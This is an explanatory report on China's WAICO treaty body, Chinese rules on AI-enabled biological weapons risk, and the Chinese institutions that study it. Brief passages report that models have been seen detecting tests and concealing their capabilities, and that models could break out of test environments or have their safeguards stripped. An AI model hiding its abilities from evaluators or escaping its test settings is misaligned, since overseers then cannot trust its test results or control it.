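International bodies usually enter the UN system in one of two ways. A UN organ can create a body that then answers to it, as the General Assembly did with the children's fund UNICEF. Or states can found a body by a separate treaty, as they did with the World Health Organization. Under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter, that body then signs an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly has to approve the agreement.

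WAICO has its own treaty and could seek such an agreement with the UN later. The World Intellectual Property Organization did this in 1974, four years after its founding treaty took effect. Without an agreement, the General Assembly has no say over WAICO's budget, leadership or programme, and non-member states have no right to a seat. Under Article 103, the UN Charter overrides the WAICO agreement wherever a member's obligations under the two conflict, but the same rule applies to every treaty, including those that never mention the UN.

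### Safety and biological risk

The agreement covers AI safety in general terms. China's Foreign Ministry says it aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC says it also aims to mitigate risks and promote "trustworthy" AI. Their summaries and Zakon.kz's don't mention safety testing, incident reporting or biological risk. The clearest limit is in Zakon.kz's summary, which says the work covers only AI for civilian purposes.

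That limit would presumably keep a state's military programmes off the agenda. It need not exclude cases in which a criminal misuses a civilian chatbot or a biological AI model. The Council could create working groups on such cases, but whether it will is a political question. The planning commission's July plan, which Trivium China reads as WAICO's to-do list, offers little on safety beyond platforms for exchanging good practice.

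Testing is easier to imagine, because members could pool experts and evaluate open-weight models without the developer's help. Several members could not afford to do this alone. Incident reporting would require members to agree on what counts as an incident, how fast to report it, and who may see a report that describes a dangerous weakness. They would also need the cooperation of the companies concerned, and the United States, whose companies build many of the most capable models, has not joined. A warning system among the present members would mainly cover Chinese models, though it would still be useful to countries that rely on those models.

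### Since July 2026

Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join, but the state is bound only once it ratifies, accepts or approves the text. China was the first to do so, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Guo said the approval showed China's commitment to the preparations, and that Beijing would work to bring the organisation into operation. Chinese officials were therefore still describing WAICO as being set up almost four months after its launch.

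Russia followed within two weeks. On 18 November, the state news site Vesti.ru reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and instructed the Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government. According to an article on Klerk.ru, the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The same article says the agreement entered into force on 26 November 2026, but further down it gives that date for the Russian decree, so it is weak evidence that WAICO has legally existed since then.

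WAICO has made less progress on its leadership and projects than on its paperwork. After the second round of signatures, SESEC wrote that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, and in November Guo named neither a head nor a first project. Chinese commentary sometimes mentions WAICO alongside the 5,000 training places that Xi offered developing countries. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a set of podcast notes from CISS at Tsinghua University, lists both as results of the Shanghai conference. The training places are a Chinese pledge, so they don't count as something WAICO has done.

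### A voice for excluded states, or a split?

Guterres made the best-known case for the new body at the Shanghai conference. According to Xinhua, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Most of the signatories have no part in the G7's work on AI and little influence on the EU's AI Act, even if it affects what they can buy. SESEC calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which developed around the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeats an Asian diplomat's remark to Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

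This is a good argument against leaving AI to the G7, but a weaker one for creating a body outside the UN. All these states already have a vote in the UN, where a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI have begun work. Russia seems aware of this problem. Its Foreign Ministry said that WAICO should treat the UN as the central forum for global discussion of AI and assist the negotiations there, according to a TASS report republished by the news site Rambler.

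How much WAICO duplicates the UN's work depends on what it ends up doing. It would add something by training a ministry's engineers or finding it a supplier, which the UN's panel and dialogue are not set up to do. If the Council starts negotiating principles for governing AI, it will repeat the UN's work with fewer than a quarter of the UN's members.

Other critics worry more about rivalry than about duplication. Chatham House thinks China's strategy is to court the Global South and use its support to set international norms. It cites a private conversation with a Chinese official about plans to greatly expand WAICO's membership, mostly with countries from the Global South. SESEC sees WAICO as an attempt to build an alternative architecture instead of accepting existing rules, and compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

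The split predates WAICO, though. TNW reported that, at a UN meeting the week before the signing, American officials argued that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good. WAICO's members also do not have to choose a side, since Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership as well.

The more serious danger is that two groups of countries will trust different safety tests. A regulator in one group might accept a safety certificate that a regulator in the other would reject, and a developer could release its model wherever the test was easier. The agreement partly addresses this by allowing the Council to admit non-members as observers. The United States or the European Union could follow the work on standards without joining, if the Council invited them and they were willing to be seen attending.

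## How do China's rules treat AI that could help make biological weapons?

China bans biological weapons by law, but no published Chinese rule expressly requires developers to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before they release it. A government-backed committee has warned since 2024 that AI could help people make biological weapons. Its guidance describes the danger in some detail but is not binding. China's binding AI rules deal mostly with content, personal data and network security, and its binding biology rules are better suited to organisms and laboratories than to software.

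### Three versions of the warning

TC260, China's national standards committee on cybersecurity, published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The English text, in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists the risk that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. It also asks for better tracing of how customers ultimately use AI systems.

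Filtering the training data is attractive for open-weight models. A developer can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous questions, but people who download the model may be able to undo that training. Knowledge the model never learned is missing from every copy unless someone adds it. Deciding what to remove is hard because much of what an attacker would want to know about a virus is also in textbooks and vaccine research. A model without that knowledge would be a poor assistant to a doctor.

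In version 2.0, published in September 2025, TC260 named the danger separately as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons". This refers to society losing control over who knows how to make a weapon, rather than to an AI system escaping its operators, the usual meaning of "loss of control" in debates about AI.

In version 2.0, TC260 also became more realistic about filtering training data. According to China Daily, the new version acknowledges that the broad data sets behind AI models may well include basic knowledge related to these weapons, and that some systems use retrieval-augmented generation. Such systems search a collection of documents when a user asks a question, and the model uses the results to answer. Removing information from the training data does not help if the model can find it in those documents, so the developer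 or operator would also have to control what the system can search. TC260 said it feared that extremists or terrorists would use such tools to design and make weapons, and that existing controls would fail.

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. It worked under the CAC's guidance. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists a CAC technical centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the drafters. A Korean column, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, puts the total at 26 research institutes, universities and companies.

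TC260's revision, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), was mainly about AI that acts, such as agents and robots. Its chapter on the risks of using AI covers agents first, then robots and other machines that AI controls, and then cyberattacks. In the Chinese text, the annex on managing agents is nine pages long and the annex on grading risks is three. Neither the official notice nor the state media's accounts of the changes mention biological weapons. The Korean column reports that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that American politicians discuss, but it quotes nothing on biology, and its examples of new material are about agents, robots and regulatory experiments.

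Some general passages in version 3.0 still matter for biology. TC260 warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. This is the main difficulty with releasing a biological AI model openly. TC260 also describes models that detected that they were being tested and concealed their capabilities. A low score on a test of biological knowledge is less reassuring if a model can do this. The committee also wants China to study internationally agreed principles for "catastrophic" AI risks, which would naturally include an engineered epidemic.

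Version 3.0 also lists forbidden conduct for anyone who downloads and uses an open model, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a programme on the state broadcaster CCTV. Such a list could help a company train its staff, but it will not deter someone already planning a crime that carries a far heavier penalty.

### Legal force and risk grading

Companies have reasons to follow the Framework even though it is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave two in the CCTV interview, which 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) also carried. A company that follows the Framework will earn more trust from customers, and regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. For example, if a binding rule requires a company to take "effective measures" against some harm, an inspector can compare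 the company's measures with what TC260 recommended.

Geopolitechs observed when version 2.0 came out that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI through a technically strong committee. The Framework's advice can also gain more force over time, because it guides the drafting of national standards, which, according to OhmyNews, feed into industry rules and then company practice. Chinese national standards can be mandatory (GB), recommended (GB/T) or guidance only (GB/Z). China's 2026 standard on the identity of AI agents is a GB/Z.

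TC260 wants precautions to match the level of risk, and version 3.0 grades AI systems by how capable they are, where people use them and how widely. OhmyNews reports five levels and presents them as new in version 3.0, but version 2.0 already had a grading scheme. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the version 2.0 scheme as something for each sector's regulators to adapt.

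The grading scheme suits chatbots better than biological tools. Counting users makes sense for chatbots, because bad medical advice from one with 100 million users can do more harm than the same advice from one with a thousand. A model for designing proteins might have only a few hundred users, all of them scientists, and might be unable to hold a conversation. It would score low on scale and perhaps on capability too, although a single malicious user could be enough to cause harm. A health regulator could correct for this by giving most weight to the setting in which people use the model, but the health, agriculture or science ministry would first have to write a version of the scheme for biology.

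China's testing system is also unfinished. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system, in which companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would review some of them and make spot checks. A biological test would fit into this system easily if the outside body employed people who could judge the answers.

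### What officials said in September 2026

The day after TC260 released version 3.0, a reporter asked whether the Foreign Ministry could say more about American technology leaders' calls to slow down AI, and how China assessed the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. Yicai put the second question in its headline. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not mention biology in his reply.

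He came closest when he said that China was improving its laws, policies and ethical rules to prevent "the abuse and misuse of AI", in the translation quoted by ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He also said that governments should strengthen safeguards against AI getting out of control, pointed to the new Framework and called for the UN to lead. These remarks were general enough to apply equally to deepfakes or job losses.

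Guo's wording widened the gap slightly. He said that China took AI's "inherent and secondary" risks seriously, a pair of terms Xi Jinping had used in July. TC260 divides AI risks into three categories. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, application risks come from people misusing it, and secondary risks are wider effects on society, including AI that escapes human control. Misuse by terrorists is an application risk, a category that Guo's phrase leaves out. TC260's categories also suggest that Xi did not mean risks from misuse when he referred to "secondary" risks.

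The omission was probably deliberate. The question came after the regular press conference, and the ministry posted the reply on its website, so officials had some time to choose the words. The omission does not mean the government denies the danger, since TC260 had described it in print a year earlier. Guo could have repeated that warning without announcing new policy. The ministry may have avoided it because it was complaining about American "threat narratives" that same week, and agreeing that AI might help make a biological weapon would have supported the people it was criticising, but this is a guess. The reply shows only that China officially opposes the misuse of AI in general.

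Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, had more reason than a diplomat to mention biological weapons in his article that month, because his ministry would help investigate a suspected attack. He listed six risks, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises:

1. Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
2. AI could transform cyberattacks. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
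3. Chinese users could leak secrets by typing them into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI could use controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. AI could develop faster than the laws and ethical rules that govern society.
6. AI could change warfare.

None of the six is biological. A translator's summary of the ministry's warnings mentions using AI to create weapons, but HK01's account mentions weapons only in connection with cyberattacks and war. Chen's remedies included stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and regular guides for companies on preventing risks. Such guides could cover biology, but nothing in his list suggests it is a priority.

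### Binding rules and planned rules on AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI mainly through registration. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, including most laboratories.

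TC260 published the test for registration in February 2024. Companies must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those in a sample. The 31 risks include subversion, terrorism, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Biological weapons are not among them, although an examiner could treat a request for help with one as terrorism. TC260 asked companies, in a general passage before the requirements, to watch for the use of generative AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but a company can pass without asking its model about either.

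In 2025 a national GB/T standard took over this role. It is officially only a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to persuade the CAC that its assessment was adequate. Later evaluations of Chinese models do include biology questions, but most of these evaluations come from research groups, not the registration system.

Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the May 2026 policy on AI agents covers "operational loss of control", a term used in the policy. Developers should stop improper behaviour by an agent, tell users what it decides on its own, and leave the final decision to the user. This would help if an agent working for an honest biologist began doing something dangerous. But giving the final decision to a user who is planning harm would not protect anyone, so the developer would have to make the agent refuse.

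China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. It would also carry much more legal force than a voluntary standard, because Chinese law forbids companies from selling or providing products and services that fail a mandatory one. The drafters seem to be focused on dangers other than biological ones. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about models that break out of test environments and attack real computer systems.

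A general AI law is further away, although the planning commission says it is speeding up the work. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, which commits the state to supporting research and strengthening oversight but sets no test for dangerous abilities. Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that people who think Beijing dismisses AI risk overlook how much regulation it is already planning. She may well be right, but laboratories can publish models now without being bound by the rules still being planned.

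### Controls on biology

Under the Biosecurity Law, in force since 15 April 2021, anyone who carries out prohibited biotechnology work faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan (roughly 140,000 to 1.4 million US dollars), or more if the profits were large. The authorities can also confiscate equipment and technical data. The health, science and agriculture departments divide enforcement among themselves. Making or acquiring a biological weapon can also lead to criminal prosecution.

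For ordinary research, the law divides biotechnology projects into high, medium and low risk. Each organisation must classify its own project and watch for changes. High-risk and medium-risk projects must be approved by the authorities or filed with them, and only organisations legally established in China may carry them out. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) introduced a similar three-level system in 2017. That system depends a good deal on honest self-assessment, because officials cannot inspect a project that its leader has classed as low-risk and never reported.

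Rules on pathogen laboratories are older and stricter. The State Council first issued them in 2004, a year after the SARS epidemic. They sort disease-causing microbes into four classes and laboratories into four safety levels, and only laboratories at the two highest levels may work with the most dangerous microbes. Those laboratories need national accreditation, and experiments with such microbes need approval from the health or agriculture authorities. Private individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory. These rules seriously hinder anyone who wants to test a harmful idea from an AI system legally, but they do less to stop someone who works in secret with equipment that regulators don't know about.

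DNA synthesis is the step that most easily turns a design on a computer into a physical object. A researcher sends a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. The company can screen the order by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. As of 2025, China had no published national rule requiring this screening, and neither did several other countries. Britain relied on voluntary guidance, and the American requirements applied through federal research funding.

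Some Chinese suppliers screen orders anyway. GenScript, which does much of its manufacturing in Nanjing, helped found an international industry group whose members promise to screen orders. The Tianjin Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for biologists that Chinese scientists helped write, encourage responsible behaviour more generally. But a malicious customer can still look for a supplier that has not promised to screen orders.

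Article 39 of the Biosecurity Law might offer a way to close this gap. It requires buyers of certain equipment and "special biological factors" on an official control list to register their purchases, and it forbids individuals to buy or own these items. Officials could try to use the list to cover some kinds of synthetic DNA. That would create a record of who bought what, but it would not require suppliers to check each sequence. New AI-generated designs also may not resemble anything on a list.

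### Releasing a biological AI model

Suppose a university laboratory in Shanghai has trained a model to predict how changes to a protein affect its function. Some of the training data came from viruses because the team works on vaccines. The team wants to put the model's parameters online for anyone to download. The table lists the rules that would apply.

| Step | Main rule | Does it bind? | Who enforces it |
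|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the training data | Framework's advice on weapons data | No | Nobody |
| Review the ethics | Measures on science and technology ethics review (2023) | Yes | The university's committee, under MOST and other ministries |
| Classify the project's risk | Biosecurity Law | Yes, if computer work counts as biotechnology research | MOST, health or agriculture authorities |
| Order DNA to check predictions | No general duty to screen orders, as of 2025 | No | The supplier, if it chooses |
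| Experiment with pathogens | Pathogen laboratory regulations | Yes | Health or agriculture authorities |
| Test the model for misuse | Framework's guidelines for developers | No | Nobody, though regulators may use them as a yardstick |
| Publish the parameters | Interim Measures on generative AI | Probably not for a download | CAC |
| Let foreigners download them | Export Control Law | Yes, for listed technology | Ministry of Commerce |
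| Deal with a cyber incident | Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Yes | CAC |

A team developing a biological AI model must decide early whether China's Biosecurity Law applies to work done entirely on a computer. The law defines biotechnology research as using science and engineering to understand, modify, synthesise or exploit living things. A model that predicts how proteins behave helps people understand them, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that the law applies. But the law's three risk levels depend on the harm an activity might cause to health, farming or the environment, and officials are used to judging that for experiments. A cautious team would consult the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), while a team in a hurry would class its model as low-risk and continue, which might be defensible.

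China requires ethics review for sensitive research in the life sciences and AI, so the team would need one if the university considered the project sensitive. A few kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts, including those that create new species with major effects on human health or the environment, and those that develop certain AI systems that can influence public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions about safety. A protein model does not clearly belong to any of these groups, so the university's own committee would probably decide alone. Its members may know much more about patient consent than about how someone could misuse a downloaded model.

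China's AI rules barely apply when the laboratory publishes the model, because the CAC regulates services and the laboratory is putting a file online. It is also unclear whether protein sequences count as "content" under the Interim Measures. The CAC would have a stronger case for applying the Measures if the team built a public website where people could ask the model questions in Chinese. Even then, registration depends on influence over public opinion, which a protein tool hardly has. A less dangerous chatbot might therefore face more scrutiny from the CAC than the protein model.

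How export controls would apply is harder to predict. China's list of dual-use goods covers certain pathogens, toxins, genetic material and equipment, and the technology related to them. The list was written with things like fermenters and production methods in mind, and a model's trained parameters may not count. The team can ask the Ministry of Commerce before it publishes, since the Export Control Law lets exporters consult the ministry when they are unsure.

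The Biosecurity Law forbids biotechnology work that endangers public health, and the health or science authorities could still try to use it to stop the release of a dangerous model. They would need to find out about the release in time, and nothing in the table guarantees that they would.

With so little law on the actual release, the team might borrow a company's policy. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, published one in December 2026. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels:

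- Level 1 is for models weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may publish their parameters.
- Level 2 is for models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but are behind the world's best. DeepSeek first checks them against its safety limits, reduces the risks, tests them without their guardrails and obtains explicit approval. It also considers releasing them in stages.
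- Level 3 is for models at or beyond the world's best. DeepSeek keeps the parameters private unless it can show, and record internally, that the remaining risk is well below its limits.

It is sensible for the Shanghai team to test a model without its guardrails, because an attacker may be able to remove them. The levels are less useful. They compare a model with its rivals, so each time somebody publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek can publish more without further checks. One more model may add little danger if an equally capable one is already available, but a specialised biological model could be weaker than its rivals at most tasks and still be the best at the one that matters to an attacker. DeepSeek also enforces the policy on itself.

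If the model is good, other developers will build on it after its release, as they already do with other Chinese models. According to the summary of the Trivium China Podcast, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, are now based on Chinese ones. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could make Beijing reconsider open releases, and that Beijing would be more likely to end them than to tell others what had happened.

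The reporting rules partly support that expectation. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. He adds that many Chinese AI developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. If someone broke into the Shanghai university's network, the team might have to tell the authorities within hours. If someone legally downloaded the model and used it to design something harmful, no network would have failed, so the cyber incident rules would probably not apply. The health authorities might be the first to learn of it, through the infectious disease reporting system, once people were ill.

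## Which state-backed institutions study biological risk from AI?

China has state-backed experts on biological weapons and experts on AI risk, but only a few have publicly worked on the two together. A biosecurity centre at Tianjin University has the best-documented influence on government, mostly on China's international proposals for how biologists should conduct their work. Many of China's leading AI safety experts work at Tsinghua University or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, advise officials and speak at international meetings. Their warnings about AI and biology are much easier to trace than any effect they have had on Chinese rules.

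### The Tianjin centre

Tianjin University founded its Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy in September 2016. Two months later, the centre's experts attended the BWC's review conference with the Foreign Ministry. China Daily's *TJU's commitment to Biosafety* (2018), a promotional page, reports that Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese delegation, spoke there of "long-term cooperation" between government departments and the centre. Because the centre was only two months old, he was presumably describing an intention or earlier work by the same scholars.

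The Education Ministry made the centre a "strategic research base" that December. In October 2017 Li Bingzhi, a professor at the university, represented the Ministry of Science and Technology in talks at the US State Department on implementing the chemical and biological weapons treaties. A month later the centre applied to the United Nations for status as a non-governmental organisation. This would help its staff take part in treaty meetings under their own name, although they had also drafted a paper for the Chinese government.

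The founding director, Weiwen Zhang, earned a doctorate in microbiology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1996, then taught at Arizona State University and led research at a US Department of Energy laboratory, according to his Tianjin University biography. He is now a chief scientist in China's national programme on synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms with new functions. In 2019 he was the only Asian among six experts who helped the World Organisation for Animal Health write guidelines on dual-use veterinary research, as Tianjin University (2019) reported.

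Much of the centre's known funding comes from the National Key Research and Development Program. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) acknowledge two of its grants in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists*, and Tianjin University says two other researchers received money through three sub-projects on synthetic biology. The state is therefore paying some of the same people to advance a technology and to study its misuse. Their expertise helps them judge the work, but they also have a professional interest in seeing it continue.

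AI is a small part of the centre's public profile. Its Tianjin University website lists biosafety analysis, national security, dual-use biotechnology, synthetic biology, microbiology and genomics as research interests, and links its mission to Xi Jinping's "overall national security" concept. The university's language model specialists work in a different group. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12*, a 2024 newsletter, describes a study from Xiong Deyi's laboratory at the university on whether models represent human values consistently across 16 languages, a topic unrelated to pathogens. Zhang personally signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, which gives affiliations for identification only.

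### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

The centre is best known for the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. They began as a model code for biologists, which the centre drafted and China and Pakistan submitted to the BWC review conference in 2016. The two countries followed it with another paper in 2018. That June, the Foreign Ministry, the centre and the treaty's support office held a workshop in Tianjin. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from what is now North Macedonia who chaired the treaty's meetings that year, suggested there adding the city's name to the proposal.

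In January 2021, according to Wang and colleagues, the centre began redrafting the text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, engineering and medicine. More than 20 scientists from 16 countries discussed the draft at two online workshops in April and May. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the finished Guidelines on 7 July and encouraged its members to build them into their own codes.

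The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security confirms that the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported the drafting while the two countries were publicly accusing each other over the origins of COVID-19. One of the Chinese drafters, Leifan Wang, is a law scholar qualified to practise in both New York and China, according to WHO's short biography, *Leifan Wang*. That background probably made it easier to find wording both sides could accept.

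The Guidelines consist of ten principles. In summary, they expect scientists to:

1. use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse;
2. know and obey the relevant laws, including the ban on biological weapons;
3. work with integrity, and take steps to prevent the misuse of biological products, data, expertise and equipment;
4. protect the people and animals they study;
5. identify and manage risks at every stage of a project;
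6. keep themselves and their colleagues trained;
7. weigh benefits against possible harm before they publish;
8. discuss the risks and benefits of their work with the public;
9. help their institutions to oversee research and prevent misuse;
10. cooperate across borders and share what they learn.

The Guidelines don't mention AI, but some of the principles would still apply to biological AI models, because these are built from biological data and contain a good deal of expertise. Under principles 3, 5 and 7, the Shanghai laboratory that wants to publish a model trained partly on viral proteins should ask who might misuse the model, reduce the risk where it can, and consider whether to publish all of it.

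The Guidelines would give the team little help with the answer. They include no test for a model, no level of capability that should delay a release and no advice on files that can't be recalled. They also address biologists and their institutions, so a software engineer at an AI company might never have heard of them. A supplement for AI would be fairly easy to write. Wang and colleagues hope the code will be a "living instrument", and the same three organisations could revise it without waiting for the BWC's members to agree.

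Endorsements of the Guidelines do not show how many laboratories follow them. Xue's 2023 presentation to BWC delegates, *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers*, described the centre's efforts to spread the Guidelines through teaching in China and abroad. She noted that this approach misses community laboratories and "biohackers", who work outside the universities and companies that would normally provide the training. It also misses people who run biological AI models at home. Courses reach people who are willing to be taught, so they are better at preventing careless publication than at stopping a determined attacker.

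### The exchanges with Johns Hopkins

The two centres had worked together before they began drafting in 2021. On 26 July 2019 they held a one-day meeting in Washington for more than 100 people, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (2019). Open Philanthropy, an American funder, supported the project. Scholars ran the event, but officials from the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the US State Department spoke on the same panel, so each government could hear the other outside a negotiation.

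Some Chinese speakers acknowledged problems at home. Youhai Sun, dean of Tianjin University's law school, said that enforcement needed to improve and that the 2018 experiment on human embryos in China had got around the rules. Zhang said that biosafety measures were often poorly implemented and too few experts worked on the subject. Speakers from both countries also criticised the state of international cooperation. Christopher Park of the State Department said that no single body oversaw dual-use technologies, and Xiaodong Lyu of the Foreign Ministry said that existing collaboration was unsatisfactory.

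Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, asked whether states have any right to know when another state is doing work that could lead to the uncontrolled spread of a lethal pathogen. The meeting didn't settle the question, which would be at least as hard to settle for a dangerous AI model, since a model can be copied and leaves less to inspect than a laboratory. AI hardly came up at the meeting, and machine learning appears in the meeting report only as one of the tools that Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, combined with synthetic biology.

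The organisers tentatively planned another session in China for 2020, but the pandemic closed the country's borders to most foreigners that March. By 2021 the partners were meeting by video. The exchange still led to a text that scientific academies around the world endorsed, which most unofficial dialogues don't achieve.

### Tsinghua University and the academy

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) approaches the subject from a foreign policy background. Its head is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and it has talked with American think tanks about AI and national security for years. Its most specific public work on biology is *AI × Bio* (2026), a podcast episode dated 17 August. In it, deputy director Xiao Qian interviewed Bao Yuhan of Beijing Foreign Studies University and Xu Jia of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory,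 which tests models for dangerous abilities.

The episode covered questions a regulator would need to answer. One was how to measure uplift rather than only test whether a model refuses a request. Another was whether to put safeguards in the model, in the software tools around it, at the companies that make DNA or in the laboratory. Each choice would make a different Chinese authority responsible. The episode shows that Tsinghua's foreign policy experts are discussing the problem in some detail, but not that any ministry has accepted their views.

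Two other Tsinghua scientists, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of the university's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), met foreign colleagues at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April that year. They signed a statement that called AI-driven cyberattacks and the spread of technology for biological misuse shared threats, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Their most urgent forecast was that groups with limited technical ability might acquire some of the methods of state hackers within a year. The Safe AI Forum and an institute at Oxford organised the meeting, so it was not a Tsinghua or Chinese government event.

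The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is the state's main research organisation, and Zeng Yi, a professor at its Institute of Automation, is its most prominent commentator on extreme AI risks. He has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference published a proposal for a global AI safety framework that he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the proposal, which puts the UN at the centre of the framework and includes the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks it covers.

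Zeng also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. He sits on a national committee on AI governance, and in March 2024 the Beijing city government appointed him to an expert committee on AI strategy. According to Concordia AI, he was the strategy committee's only known member who had publicly expressed major concerns about the most advanced systems. He therefore has a regular opportunity to raise biological misuse with officials, although most of the other experts there have different priorities.

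### Disease control and the cabinet's think tank

The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) would be among the first to investigate an outbreak, whatever its cause. Its virology institute houses a biosafety laboratory and a national laboratory for the "intelligent tracking and forecasting" of infectious diseases, according to an affiliation listed in an article by Liu, Wong and colleagues. The second laboratory's name suggests that the institute wants to use computing to spot epidemics early. Early detection would help as much against an AI-assisted attack as against a natural outbreak, but it is different from studying how AI could help an attacker.

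The institute contributes to debates on strategy. Its scientists wrote *Accelerating biosafety capacity building to ensure national biosecurity* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2023) with colleagues from CAS and the Academy of Military Sciences. State grants paid for the work, and it appeared in the strategy and policy decisions section of CAS's bulletin. The article treats biosecurity as part of national security and calls for building capacity faster. The collaboration shows that Chinese biosecurity expertise spans civilian and military institutions, which makes some foreign partners wary of working with Chinese experts.

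In January 2024 Zhang Ruiqing, a researcher at a government think tank, published the clearest early argument that AI and biotechnology together create new biological risks. She works for an institute of the Development Research Center, which answers directly to the State Council. According to Concordia AI's summary, her article covers risks from both language models and biological design tools, and warns that the design tools might propose dangerous substances that are not on any control list. It calls for international cooperation against both accidents and deliberate misuse.

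Eight months later, TC260 included a warning about biological weapons in the first version of its Safety Governance Framework. Given the timing, Zhang Ruiqing's article may have influenced the committee, but its members could also have read the same foreign research she had. Version 1.0 warned about non-experts but did not specifically address design tools, the less familiar half of her argument.

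### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that appeared in public in February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) says that leading Chinese institutions launched it as the country's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, unlike the English one, and calls it a "research network", which better describes its structure.

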